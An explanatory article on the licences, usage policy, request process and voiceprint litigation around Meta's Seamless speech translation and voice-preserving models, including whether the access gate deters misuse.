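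### Licences and the request form

Meta released the Seamless family under several licences. The code and some research tools in its repository are under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The main models have stricter terms. Meta's *seamless-m4t-large* (2023) is under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people share and adapt the model for non-commercial purposes if they credit Meta.

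| Material | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Code and some research tools | MIT | Yes |
| SeamlessM4T and SeamlessStreaming | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No |
| SeamlessExpressive and Seamless | Seamless Licensing Agreement | No |
| AudioSeal, including its weights | MIT since April 2024 | Yes |

According to its *AudioSeal* page, Meta extended the MIT licence to AudioSeal's model weights on 2 April 2024, which allowed commercial products to use the watermark. Meta added the training code that June. A looser licence makes sense for a safeguard, because a watermark is more useful when more companies apply it. Meta has made no similar change for the translation models.

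Meta's *Seamless Licensing Agreement* (2023) is stricter than the Creative Commons licence. It permits only noncommercial research, which it defines as research, development, education, processing or analysis with no direct or indirect commercial gain. The limit covers the model's output as well as the model, so a company can't use SeamlessExpressive to dub an advertisement, even if someone else runs the software. Users may not disguise their location, or remove or bypass Meta's protections, which would include the watermark. If they break the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and they must then delete the model.

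Users must also follow Meta's *Seamless Acceptable Use Policy*, which applies to the public demo too. It prohibits fraud, imitating a person's voice without consent or legal right, and presenting the output as human. It also prohibits using the models for any decisions about health, money, safety or legal matters. This is a significant restriction for a translation tool, since people with limited English often need help with these subjects.

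To get the model, applicants first fill in a form on Meta's website and accept the licence and the policy. They then submit a second form on Hugging Face with the same email address, or Meta will reject the request. On its *SeamlessExpressive* page, Meta promises an answer in one to two days. Applicants must give contact details and agree to the terms, but the instructions mention no check on whose voices they plan to translate.

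### Illinois, Texas and the voiceprint lawsuit

Laws on voice data have also affected who can use Meta's voice tools. In Illinois, a company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint, a mathematical description of a person's voice. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A Texas law also covers voiceprints, and in 2024 Meta paid the state $1.4 billion to settle claims under it.

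Meta barred people in both states from its demo of Audiobox, another voice-copying model. VentureBeat's *Meta unveils Audiobox, an AI that clones voices and generates ambient sounds* attributed this to state laws against the kind of audio collection the demo involved. The SeamlessExpressive demo also recorded users' voices and so raised the same legal problem, but it is less clear whether Meta barred the same people from it.

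In May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, audiobook narrators and other voice professionals sued Meta over the recordings it used for training. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meta took their voiceprints without consent to build SeamlessM4T and three other audio models. It also alleges that Meta excludes only Illinois and Texas from the voice translation feature for Reels, and cites this as evidence that Meta knew about its legal duties. The plaintiffs acknowledge that they don't know exactly which recordings Meta used.

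Part of the technical argument is also weak because the complaint attributes features of SeamlessExpressive to SeamlessM4T, namely producing speech in target voices and preserving the speaker's characteristics across languages. SeamlessM4T doesn't copy voices, so its output is poor evidence that it stores the voices it learned from. The plaintiffs may still have a case if Meta extracted voiceprints during training.

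They want the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed data. Such an order would do little about the copies of SeamlessM4T that other people have already downloaded.

### Openness and the value of the gate

Early reactions to the release included praise for how easy it was to try. The software developer Simon Willison recommended the demo, which returned a webcam video with the user's speech translated into another language, and noted that the main SeamlessM4T v2 model was a 9-gigabyte file on Hugging Face. Public access also let other researchers test the models on their own recordings.

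Meta described its first Seamless release as "open-sourced", but the models don't meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on commercial use. "Open weights" is more accurate, since anyone may download the SeamlessM4T files but may not use them commercially. Meta faced a similar complaint about its language model Llama 2. The Verge's *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023) reported that some people in the open-source world saw that model's openness "with an asterisk", because its licence was free for many users but still limited. The Seamless models have tighter limits than Llama 2, which many companies could use commercially. For example, a start-up couldn't build a paid interpreting service on SeamlessM4T, though a small charity could run it without charge.

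The argument for restricting access to SeamlessExpressive is that copying voices carries risks that ordinary translation doesn't. Meta had refused to release Voicebox in June 2023, citing possible misuse. The request form for SeamlessExpressive was a compromise between withholding a voice model and publishing it freely. It gives Meta a record of who accepted the terms and may discourage casual misuse.

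Meta's requirement that people fill in a form to get SeamlessExpressive probably does little to stop a determined impersonator. Someone refused access can still clone voices with XTTS, a publicly available synthesiser that matched speakers' voices better than SeamlessExpressive did in Meta's own comparison. The licence also lets approved users pass the model on to people who haven't filled in the form, provided that they include the agreement and the recipient follows the same terms.
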